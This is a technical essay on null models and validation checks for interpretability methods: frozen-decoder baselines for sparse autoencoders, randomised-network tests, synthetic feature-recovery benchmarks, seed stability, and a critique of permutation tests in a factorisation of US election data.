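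In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and even the best match for a given feature among 73,728 random directions would be only about 0.1. After soft-frozen training, the match could be 0.6 or slightly more. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the baseline cannot have learned meaningful directions. But the calculation rules out only a close match, so every latent could still point partly towards something real.

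The table suggests that the learned part matters. Even with a minimum cosine of 0.95, training can still determine up to 0.31 of each direction's length. Freezing the decoder completely lowers explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43 and the editing score from 0.68 to 0.56. Explained variance is higher when the frozen directions match the data's covariance, at 0.57, or 0.58 in a second SAE design. Those directions are not wholly random, however, since they favour the parts of the space where the activations vary most.

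The soft-frozen baseline, whose directions stay near their starting points, resembles an ordinary SAE early in training. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 10 per cent of training, one SAE already explained 0.82 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, while its directions typically still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their starting points. If a fully trained SAE only matches the baseline on a metric, this shows that later training adds little to that metric, but it does not show that random directions would do as well.

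The interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, not on its decoder direction. An encoder can still learn useful activations when the decoder is frozen, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant null model for these scores. It does noticeably worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. Even if all of those scored 1 and the rest scored 0.7, the mean would be 0.79, well below the trained SAE's 0.90.

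The criticism of probing is better supported. The frozen encoder reached 0.64 with activations fixed mostly at random, and the frozen decoder came within 0.03 of the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A good probing score for the best latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

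The causal editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, so the floor is about 0.5. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE was 0.22 above this floor and the uniformly random frozen decoder was only 0.06 above it. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so there was almost no improvement for the baselines to match. One frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.50 on probing, but it still scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE.

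Across models, layers and baselines, the trained SAE's advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the non-significant results are weak evidence of no difference. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general, and recommend reporting the gap on each metric instead of a single pass or fail. Their synthetic tests, where the true features are known, give more direct evidence of whether SAEs find the right components.

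### The dead-salmon test and four ways to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns comparisons like these into a formal test. The analyst runs the complete method on a set of randomised networks and calculates the p-value as for data shuffles. Twenty random networks can give a p-value just under 0.05. This takes little compute for a simple probe, but Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a powerful chip to train each SAE, so twenty would take about 240 hours for a single layer. The SAE studies above compared only a handful of runs, so they are demonstrations rather than tests of this kind.

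The paper applies the test to linear probes, comparing each with 100 random networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but no layer was significantly better than its random counterparts. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and random layers preserve it. The useful quantity is therefore how much the trained network adds.

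The third experiment tested how well a probe on Pythia-160M could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random networks kept their learned embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did significantly better. If the embeddings had been random too, the trained layers would have appeared to add geographical information that was already in the embeddings. The choice of weights to randomise therefore depends on which part of the network the claim is about.

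The paper's larger argument is that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate and can go wrong in four ways. Each has a counterpart in factorisation:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the random seed or the sample, or the analyst has not corrected for testing many things. SAEs that find different latents in each run are an example.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a few fixed components cannot describe the data.
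- *Non-identifiability*: incompatible explanations fit equally well, as AΦ and (AM)(M⁻¹Φ) do.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim*: the analyst measures one thing and reports another, for example by treating low reconstruction error as evidence that the network uses a component.

Ordinary statistics can deal with the first problem, and random networks help most with the last. Random networks don't help with non-identifiability, which the paper considers the most serious problem, because factorisations with the same product outperform them by the same margin.

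The paper proposes testing the network further by intervening on its internal units. Suppose two units each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that contains only the first unit predicts every output correctly, and so does one that contains only the second. The two are equally simple, so a preference for simple explanations does not favour either. But if the analyst sets the first unit to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, and the explanation that contains only the second unit wrongly predicts 0. Setting the second unit to 1 instead rules out the explanation that contains only the first, which leaves the explanation with both units. In a large network, however, the analyst does not know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

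### Scrambled labels and matched covariances

Random directions can also serve as a null model for a single component, but the result can depend on how the analyst draws them. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether language models reuse the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Before each multiple-choice question, the model read that an expert favoured a wrong option. In Llama-3.2-3B, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 percentage points, yet fewer than 1 per cent of the model's explanations mentioned the cue.

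Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the model's activations that tracked which option the cue had named, with an R² of about 0.95 on questions not used to fit it. Erasing that direction moved the model's next-word probabilities at the start of its explanation only 0.28 per cent of the way towards those a different cue would have produced, but the effect was statistically clear.

The study compared the real direction with two null directions. The first null was a random direction drawn to match the covariance of the activations. Erasing the real direction had a significantly larger effect in all three repetitions, even though erasing the random one changed the activations about 1.9 times as much. The second null came from the same fitting procedure, run after randomly relabelling the options for each question. Erasing it changed the activations about as much as erasing the real direction and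 reproduced between 61 and 76 per cent of the effect. The study had required this share to be reliably below 50 per cent, so the claim failed, though it would have appeared to succeed if the study had used only the covariance-matched null.

The scrambled direction probably did better because it was built from the same data, the differences between activations under different cues. A direction drawn from the overall covariance is more likely to reflect the question's topic or wording. But using the same data may also make the scrambled direction too similar to the real one. With at most seven options, the true differences between them span no more than six dimensions, so a random mixture of those differences can overlap with the real direction and remove some of the same information. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failed test as leaving the claim unestablished, not as proof that the model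 ignores the cue.

In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, the real direction did beat both nulls in a version of the experiment that replaced the activity along the direction with its value under the other cue. But editing the real direction also changed the activations about three times as much as editing the scrambled direction and twelve times as much as editing the covariance-matched one, so its larger effect could have come from the larger edit.

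## Tests on data whose true components are known

The frozen dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues show that some scores depend only weakly on what an SAE has learned. They don't show whether a trained SAE's latents are the right ones, because nobody knows a language model's true components. Researchers can measure how often a method finds the true components by testing it on data they made from components they chose.

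### Matching learned components to planted ones

The researcher chooses the true columns of A and a rule for generating the traces, multiplies A by the traces to make Y, and gives the method only Y. The researcher then compares the learned columns with the true ones, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns pointing the same way and 0 for columns at right angles. SAE researchers call the true components "features".

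The learned columns come in no particular order, so the researcher has to decide which column to compare with each true feature. The simplest rule matches each feature to its nearest latent, but this can count one latent several times. A latent halfway between two features at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so both features look partly recovered although no latent represents either. One-to-one matching lets each latent match only one feature, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a recovery percentage depends on the matching method.

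*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses a small experiment to show how far recovery and reconstruction can diverge. Bal trained a network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network kept 22 features and dropped the rest. Bal then trained SAEs on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some latent was at least 0.90.

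| active latents allowed | reconstruction error | features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The SAE with the lowest error was the worst at finding the features. On average, only about one of the 22 features was active at a time, so an SAE with 13 active latents could divide the signal in many other ways.

A latent can have a near-perfect cosine with a feature and still not be active at the right times. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present, and in a poorly trained one it was 17 of 22. Some of these failures occurred because the network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, d and −d. If the sign of the cosine is ignored, a latent pointing along d matches both features perfectly, but its activation can't be negative, so it responds only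 to the first. Many studies therefore also report an F1 score, which is high only if a latent is active on most of the samples that contain its feature and on few others.

### Three features out of 3,200

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each sample by adding up about 20 of them, with slightly varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the correct settings, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active. They tested four designs:

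- TopK keeps the 20 largest activations in every sample.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of samples, so that the average is 20.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the data on their own.

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 0.67 of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents in every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this explanation.

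In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 0.71 of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features while the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Those percentages count rare and common features equally. Under this frequency distribution, the most frequent 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the most frequent 43 per cent account for about 99 per cent. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, TopK missed very little of the activity in a typical sample, while the other designs missed nearly half. A researcher looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would still care about the 57 per cent of features that TopK missed.

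### How random directions explain most of the variance

An explained variance of 0.67 sounds respectable, but in this experiment it is close to what random directions would achieve. Take a sample of length 1 and 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The cosines between them have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the squares of the 20 largest add up to about S = 1.6. Weight those 20 directions by their cosines, add them up and scale the total as well as possible. The result explains roughly

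S/(1 + S) ≈ 0.6

of the sample's energy. This is a TopK SAE with random weights and no training except for one overall scale. The three designs that failed did only slightly better.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and 25 of the directions active, the explained variance is only about 0.2. Explained variance is therefore more informative in a larger space, though it can still be misleading.

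### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a test of that larger kind. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 are active at once. Some features tend to occur together. Most belong to trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two children of the same parent are never active together. The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real networks to have more features than any SAE has latents.

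No design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, and the best one-to-one match with the true directions, despite poor reconstruction. Probes trained with the correct answers reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The information was therefore easy to read from the activations, but the SAEs failed to separate it.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. They choose latents one at a time, picking whichever best fits what remains unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, the other designs explained less variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more and matched the true features even less well. A better search finds more ways to explain variance by combining wrong directions, and crowding the features together creates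 more such combinations.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three, though those three still explained 77% to 84% of the variance. Matryoshka came last, although it had come first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The two teams used different training settings and matching rules, so a ranking of SAE designs may not hold even on the same synthetic data.

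### Would the three checks have noticed?

The random dictionary in 100 dimensions is a useful test case because all of its components are meaningless. According to the formulas in earlier sections, deleting one of the 20 active latents raises the error by an average of a little over 1 per cent of the sample's energy, and each latent's Shapley value is about 3 per cent. The 20 values add up to the 60 per cent that the dictionary explains. To an analyst, all 20 latents would appear to contribute, and the Shapley values would appear to divide a substantial total fairly.

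The totals give a clue that the chosen latents aren't the true features. The leave-one-out scores add up to only about 0.25 because the latents all point partly towards the sample and therefore overlap. With the true features, the overlaps would mostly cancel and the two totals would be close. But real features that occur together can also overlap, so an analyst who didn't know the true features couldn't tell which explanation was right.

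Shuffling the fitted weights would make any of these SAEs look real, as it does for every fitted table. Shuffling the data and refitting is a better test. When features occur with unequal frequencies, this test would almost certainly reject the null model, because the common features make the units vary together and the SAEs had learned many of those features. That rejection would be correct about the data, but it would not show that the SAEs had missed over 90 per cent of the features.

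With equal frequencies, the outcome is harder to predict. The features point evenly in all directions, so the units are only weakly correlated, and the three failed designs barely beat random directions. They might fit the shuffled tables almost as well as the original. With enough samples, even a slightly better fit to the original would be significant. If the difference were not significant, an analyst might conclude that the data had no structure, even though TopK could find nearly all of it.

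A wrong factorisation can therefore pass all three checks. Scores based on removing latents can also be poor guides to how well an SAE recovers the true features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their scores on popular tests with how well they matched the true features. One test trains a classifier on two features that always occur together, removes the latents most associated with the unwanted feature, and measures how much the classifier's bias falls. When the test removed 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE built from the true features. When it removed 500, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

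A second removal test measures whether deleting latents harms one classifier more than related ones. At its standard setting, its scores had about zero correlation with recovery, while scores for reading out combinations of features from 16 latents had correlations above 0.8. The removal tests measure damage to a classifier instead of reconstruction error, so they are not strictly leave-one-out tests. They show that removing parts can have large, measurable effects that don't indicate whether the parts are correct.

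### What repeated fitting adds

Training the same SAE from several random seeds would probably have exposed the worst failures. Two runs that find almost none of the true features are unlikely to learn the same directions, because random directions in 100 dimensions almost never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared between two runs if one-to-one matching gives it the same partner for both its encoder and its decoder, with cosines of at least 0.7. By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of a run's latents appeared in no other run. The percentage of shared latents fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training.

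Some of the disagreement comes from too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but in one BatchTopK SAE only 2 per cent of latents had a strict match, rising to 29 per cent after 50 million. They also prove that the latents will eventually agree under four conditions. One is that every best solution contains the same features, which the earlier sections showed is not always true.

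More data will not help if the features are ambiguous. Gerasimov and colleagues tested their explanation for unstable latents by planting features that together filled only a small region of the space. SAEs with different seeds recovered the region but not the individual features. In GPT-2, they found that removing latents that recur in nearly every run did much more damage than removing four times as many that almost never recur. They removed more of the unstable latents because those are active less often. By contrast, Delisle and Tan found that most of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage did not recur. These results are compatible because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents, which would mostly miss a few extreme ones.

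A latent that appears with one random seed but not another can still be meaningful, because one training run can miss something that another finds. One latent that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two runs was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

Runs can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have directions d and r at right angles. A correct SAE needs two active latents whenever a golden retriever appears. An SAE can use just one by learning a latent that points along d + r and leaving its "dog" latent off. Training rewards sparsity in every run, so every run may learn the same mixture. The mixture has a cosine of 0.71 with both true features, so a threshold of 0.7 would count it as a match.

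SAEs can also agree because they were initialized with the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection, were all trained with the same seed. They think this probably explains another team's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers.

A more stable design is not necessarily more accurate. Paulo and Belrose found that older SAEs with a penalty on total activation shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs did. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that this older design did poorly on every measure on a version of SynthSAEBench with deeper trees.

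### Many explanations of one network

Repeated training cannot reveal ambiguity that remains when the network and the data are both fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured this ambiguity. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried every possible circuit linking the inputs to the output.

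They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. Each circuit was consistent with an average of 536 ways of assigning logical operations, such as AND or OR, to its units. That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

Méloux and colleagues also started with two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that behaved like each algorithm's steps, even when the researchers changed those units' values. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. Someone who found one of these explanations through ablation would have had no sign that the others existed.

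When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in these experiments had only one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes interventions for networks like this one, which actually contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient. When the data are instead too weak to choose between explanations, it proposes restricting the kinds of explanation allowed.

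### From synthetic data to real activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a minimum standard. SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few fixed directions, and synthetic data is constructed to make this true. A design that fails on such data is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may be false. Korznikov and colleagues likewise argue that a realistic version of their experiment, with features that depend on each other, could only be harder.

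That argument leaves out how crowded their 100 dimensions are. A typical feature's absolute cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would produce a figure similar to SynthSAEBench's. If real features are no more crowded than that, the 100-dimensional experiment is harder than reality in this respect, and its recovery rates could be too low.

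Some results from synthetic data also hold for language models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs do poorly despite good reconstruction, and probes beat SAEs. This agreement is encouraging but limited, because the language-model benchmarks include the removal tests that Chanin found unreliable. Nobody can set a synthetic test to match a language model either, because we don't know how many features a language model has, how often they occur together or whether they are all linear.

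Success on synthetic data is the result that transfers least well to real models. TopK recovered the true components nearly perfectly in the synthetic test, but on Gemma-2-2B its frozen versions came about as close to the trained SAE as the other designs' frozen versions did. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified data.

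## All three checks on one factorisation of US voting data

In a paper accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning in April 2026, Mudrik and colleagues applied leave-one-out tests, Shapley values and shuffle controls to one factorisation of US election results, and every result supported the components. The checks are simple enough that we can work out what each would have shown if the components had been meaningless.

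### Components that shift with party and office

The data are vote shares from 1976 to 2020 in the 50 states and Washington DC. Mudrik and colleagues sorted the parties into four groups (Democrat, Republican, Libertarian and other) and used results for three offices (president, Senate and House). That makes 12 tables, each with 51 rows. The presidential tables have 12 columns, one per election, and the others have 23.

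An analyst could give each state the same profile in all 12 tables, or fit every table separately and lose the connections between them. Mudrik and colleagues' method, MILCCI, is a compromise. For party p and office o, the model is

Y^(p,o) ≈ A^(p)Φ^(p,o) + B^(o)Ψ^(p,o).

A^(p) contains four components whose members can change with the party, and B^(o) contains four whose members can change with the office. For example, one office component includes West Virginia in House and Senate elections but not in presidential ones. Mudrik and colleagues connect this with the state's history of electing Democrats to Congress while moving towards Republicans for president. Φ and Ψ contain the traces, which can differ freely between tables.

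The fitting algorithm first updates the memberships, the numbers in A and B, by minimising the squared error plus two penalties. One pushes most memberships to zero, and the other keeps a component's versions for different parties or offices similar. The algorithm then rescales each component's memberships to add up to 1. Next it updates the traces, penalising abrupt changes and correlations between traces. It repeats these steps until the results settle. For the voting data, neither memberships nor traces could be negative.

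### Deleting one state at a time

From their leave-one-out test, which zeroed each state's profile without refitting, Mudrik and colleagues concluded that individual states make meaningful contributions.

Setting a state's memberships to zero makes the model predict that no party wins any votes there, which is worse than almost any other prediction. Suppose a state's Democratic share averages 0.48 and typically varies by 0.05 between elections. The average accounts for about 99 per cent of the energy, so the state would get a high score even if the model captured none of the changes in its votes. Replacing the state's profile with the average profile of all states would be a fairer test, because it would measure what the model has learned specifically about that state.

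The ranking also favours one-sided states. In a two-party contest, an even split has an energy of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while a 90–10 split has 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the model fits both perfectly, the one-sided state scores 64 per cent higher. A state with fewer elections in the data scores lower, even with a perfect fit, because its energy is a sum of fewer squared vote shares.

### Five hundred combinations, one answer

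Mudrik and colleagues then estimated Shapley values for the states. They drew 500 random combinations of states, set the memberships of all other states to zero, and measured how much adding each state improved the reconstruction. They sampled because an exact calculation for 52 states would involve 2⁵² combinations, about 4.5 quadrillion.

With fixed traces and squared error, the states' Shapley values equal their leave-one-out scores, so one combination would have been enough, and the Shapley values are not separate evidence.

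The figure of 52 states is probably an error, since the main text and the paper's list of abbreviations both list 51. An extra empty row would score zero and leave the other scores unchanged.

Shapley values for the eight components would have been more informative. Eight components have only 256 combinations, so the values could be computed exactly without sampling. A large gap between a component's Shapley value and its leave-one-out score would show that the component overlaps with others, which matters for a method meant to separate the effects of party and office.

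### Three null models without refitting

The permutation tests compare the original error with the errors of three randomised versions, each generated 1,000 times:

- Mudrik and colleagues reassigned complete profiles between states.
- They replaced the memberships with random numbers from a normal distribution.
- They shuffled the states separately within each component.

No randomised version fitted as well as the original, so they reported p < 0.001 for every test. The exact formula gives 1/1001, which is just below 0.001. They concluded that the voting patterns represent genuine structure. In the lay summary of the conference version, *Multi-Integration of Labels Across Categories for Component Identification in Multi-trial Time Series*, they claim more modestly that the components align with known structure.

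The p-values support neither claim, because Mudrik and colleagues shuffled the fitted memberships without refitting the model. A converged fit to pure noise would almost certainly outperform its shuffled versions too. They also tested the components one by one, and all of them passed, including an office component whose trace, they write, appears to capture "short-term variation or noise".

The p-value for a single component depends mainly on how many different ways its memberships can be arranged. If a component contained only Washington DC, about one shuffle in 51 would assign that membership back to DC, so p would be about 0.02 even if the component fitted perfectly. A component with many unequal memberships has so many possible arrangements that 1,000 shuffles would almost never include one that ties with the original.

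The random-number test is even easier to pass. A normal distribution produces negative memberships and almost no zeros, whereas the fitted memberships are sparse and never negative. The random numbers may also have been too large. The paper gives them the mean and standard deviation of "the original data". If that means the vote shares, the mean is about 0.25, because four party groups divide each total. Fitted memberships average 1/51, or about 0.02, so the random ones would be roughly 13 times as large on average.

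MILCCI does not meet the exact conditions under which a fitted table must beat its shuffles. It updates the traces after the memberships, so if it stops early, the memberships are optimal only for the previous traces. Rescaling also moves the memberships away from the values that minimised the penalised error. These departures cannot reverse the result with one component, because the states with the largest memberships are still those that follow the trace most closely, but this is not guaranteed with several overlapping components.

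The penalty on differences between versions of a component leaves another gap in the argument. It still holds if the analyst shuffles every version in the same way, because the penalty stays the same. But shuffling each version separately raises the penalty, so the original could have a higher error than a shuffled component and still be the best penalised fit. Mudrik and colleagues don't specify which they did. Because of these gaps, a shuffled component could occasionally have a lower error than the original, but the tests still provide no evidence about whether the structure is real.

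### The evidence from simulations, rival methods and history

Mudrik and colleagues' synthetic test is better evidence for the method. They planted four components in 80 simulated neurons and generated 250 trials of 500 time points each. Two components changed slightly across five levels of task difficulty, and the other two with an animal's choice between two options. MILCCI recovered memberships and traces that correlated highly with the planted ones, and did best overall among seven methods. SiBBlInGS, an earlier method from the same group, achieved similar correlations but blurred the traces.

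The test shows that MILCCI can find the right components when its assumptions hold. The simulated data had the same form as the model, apparently without measurement noise, and every method received the correct number of components. The simulation had about 25 trials for each combination of labels, whereas the voting data have one table for each combination of party and office. The simulation provided about 20 measurements for each number the model had to learn, counting every membership and trace value, while the voting data provide fewer than four, even before subtracting missing elections. MILCCI's penalties reduce its freedom to fit noise, but it could still recover components much less accurately from the voting data.

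Mudrik and colleagues also compared MILCCI with three standard factorisations of the voting data, singular value decomposition (SVD), PARAFAC and Tucker. They report that these methods fit the data poorly with the same number of components. SVD achieves the lowest possible squared error for eight components with fixed memberships. If MILCCI fits the same data better, the improvement must come from letting memberships vary with party or office, which would support the method's main idea.

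But the comparison may not have been equal. Mudrik and colleagues filled missing values with zeros for SVD. Each state normally elects senators in only two of every three election years, so SVD had to use some of its capacity to reproduce the gaps. MILCCI had an advantage if it did not have to do the same. The team also used information criteria, which penalise models for having more parameters. This is a sensible precaution against rewarding flexibility, but the penalty depends on how the analyst counts the parameters of a sparse model.

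The other methods' components were also harder to interpret, because they included most states or contained negative numbers. That is a practical reason to prefer MILCCI, but its constraints would also produce sparse, non-negative components from noise.

Several components fit what people know about US politics. Washington DC, which votes overwhelmingly Democratic, has a component largely to itself. Oregon has a higher membership in the Libertarian version of one component, and Mudrik and colleagues point to a 2001 law that made it easier for small parties to get on the ballot there. Montana and Pennsylvania stand out in the same component's version for "other" parties. The vote records show that this was mainly due to independents in Montana and, in Pennsylvania, to the Constitution Party, which has its headquarters there.

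These matches make it unlikely that the components are pure noise. They are weaker evidence for the particular grouping, because the researchers looked for explanations after seeing the results, and US history offers many candidates. In the main text, they date the split between Democrats and Republicans in one trace to about 2004 and mention the Iraq War. In the appendix, they date a split in the same trace to about 2000 and mention the disputed Bush–Gore election and the September 11 attacks. They could have explained a split in 1994 or 2008 just as easily.

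### Refitting after breaking the links between states

A better shuffle test would change the data and refit the model. It should preserve each state's long-term trend, because unrelated trends can produce large components. It should also preserve national swings. Almost every state moves towards the same party in a landslide, and a test that destroyed this pattern would reject its null model without showing that states form groups. One suitable design is:

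1. For each party and office, split every state's vote share into the state's own average and straight-line trend, the national swing in that election, and a remainder.
2. Shift each state's remainders circularly by a random number of elections. Move all parties together, so that the shares still add up to one, and leave missing elections blank.
3. Add the trends and national swings back, then refit MILCCI from scratch, using the same rule to choose the penalties.
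4. Repeat this many times and count how often the error is at least as low as the original's.

Mudrik and colleagues report that one fit to the voting data takes about 28 seconds, so 999 refits would take about eight hours on one computer. A small p-value would mean that groups of states rise and fall together in ways that their trends and the national swing don't explain.

The test would miss groups that share only a trend. One of MILCCI's party components groups Alaska, Oklahoma, Alabama, Arizona, Mississippi and Montana, and its trace shows Republican support rising while Democratic support falls. Much of that pattern would survive in the surrogates. The data are limited as well as the test, since 44 years of elections show little more than one long-term trend per state.

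A similar test could check whether the model separates party from office. Two components whose memberships never change could exchange places, one becoming an "office" component and the other a "party" component, without affecting the fit. To test the party labels, the analyst can shuffle them among the four tables for each office and refit. There are 576 distinct ways to group the tables, so trying them all would take about four and a half hours. If the true grouping fitted best, p would be 1/576, about 0.002.

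### Predicting elections the model has not seen

The voting model stops in 2020, but Mudrik and colleagues' source includes House results for 2022, and *U.S. Presidential Election Data 1912-2024* (Leip, 2025) provides presidential results for 2024. The analyst could keep the fitted memberships, estimate the 2024 traces from half of the states, and predict the vote in the other half.

Predicting each state's vote share would be too easy a test, because places like Washington DC vote Democratic every time. The model should instead predict the change since 2020 and beat a rule that gives every state the same swing. If a state gave Democrats 55 per cent in 2020 and their share fell by an average of 2 points in the first half of the states, the rule would predict 53 per cent. MILCCI's groups would be useful if they predicted which states moved more or less than the rule predicts.

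Shuffling profiles between the states in the second half would now be informative, because the algorithm did not choose the memberships to fit the 2024 results. A single election is still limited evidence, since one candidate's regional appeal could raise or lower the model's accuracy in many states at once. The analyst could repeat the test on earlier elections by fitting the model up to 1996 and predicting 2000, then up to 2000 and predicting 2004, and so on.

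Data thinning is an alternative check, but it would not catch a model that had overfitted the scandals, local candidates and other accidents of a particular election. Votes are counts, and Dharamshi and colleagues list the multinomial distribution, a standard model for votes divided among several parties, among those that an analyst can thin without knowing the underlying probabilities. But if the analyst split a state's ballots into two random piles of a million each, a party's shares in the two piles would usually differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The model would pass because both piles would reflect the same accidents.

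### Comparing the groups with an outside classification

Mudrik and colleagues suggest that the six states they group together have similar laws, such as strict voter ID laws. They cite the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), whose classification can be used to check this. A strict law requires voters without acceptable ID to take a further step after election day for their ballots to be counted.

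NCSL's *Voter ID Laws* (2025) classifies 13 of the 50 states as having strict laws, including only two of the six, Arizona and Mississippi. Six states chosen at random would include at least two strict states about half the time. If Alabama, a borderline case, also counted as strict, three of the six would be strict, and a random group would include at least three about a fifth of the time. All six states ask for some form of ID, as do 36 states in total, and six random states would all do so about 12 per cent of the time. For 2020, the last year of the voting data, NCSL classifies nine states as strict, and Arizona and Mississippi are again the only ones among the six. A random group would include at least two of those nine about 29 per cent of the time.

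The voter ID laws therefore provide almost no support for this group, and they would be an awkward benchmark even if they matched it. MIT Election Lab's *Voter identification* (2026) dates the first strict photo ID law to 2005, almost three decades after the voting data begin. It also lists a Republican takeover after years of Democratic control among the factors that commonly precede such laws. States that moved towards the Republicans might share these laws because of how they voted, so a match would not independently confirm the group.

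A fair comparison would use a classification that was chosen before anyone looked at the components and doesn't depend on election results. The analyst would count how many of a component's members share a category, then shuffle the categories between states to see how often chance gives a count at least as high. Geography could still produce a match, because neighbouring states are similar in many ways, so the shuffle should mostly swap categories between states in the same region.

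The researchers could test historical explanations by asking political scientists to explain a mixture of real and scrambled groups without telling them which were which. If the experts explained both equally convincingly, their explanations would not be evidence that the components were real.
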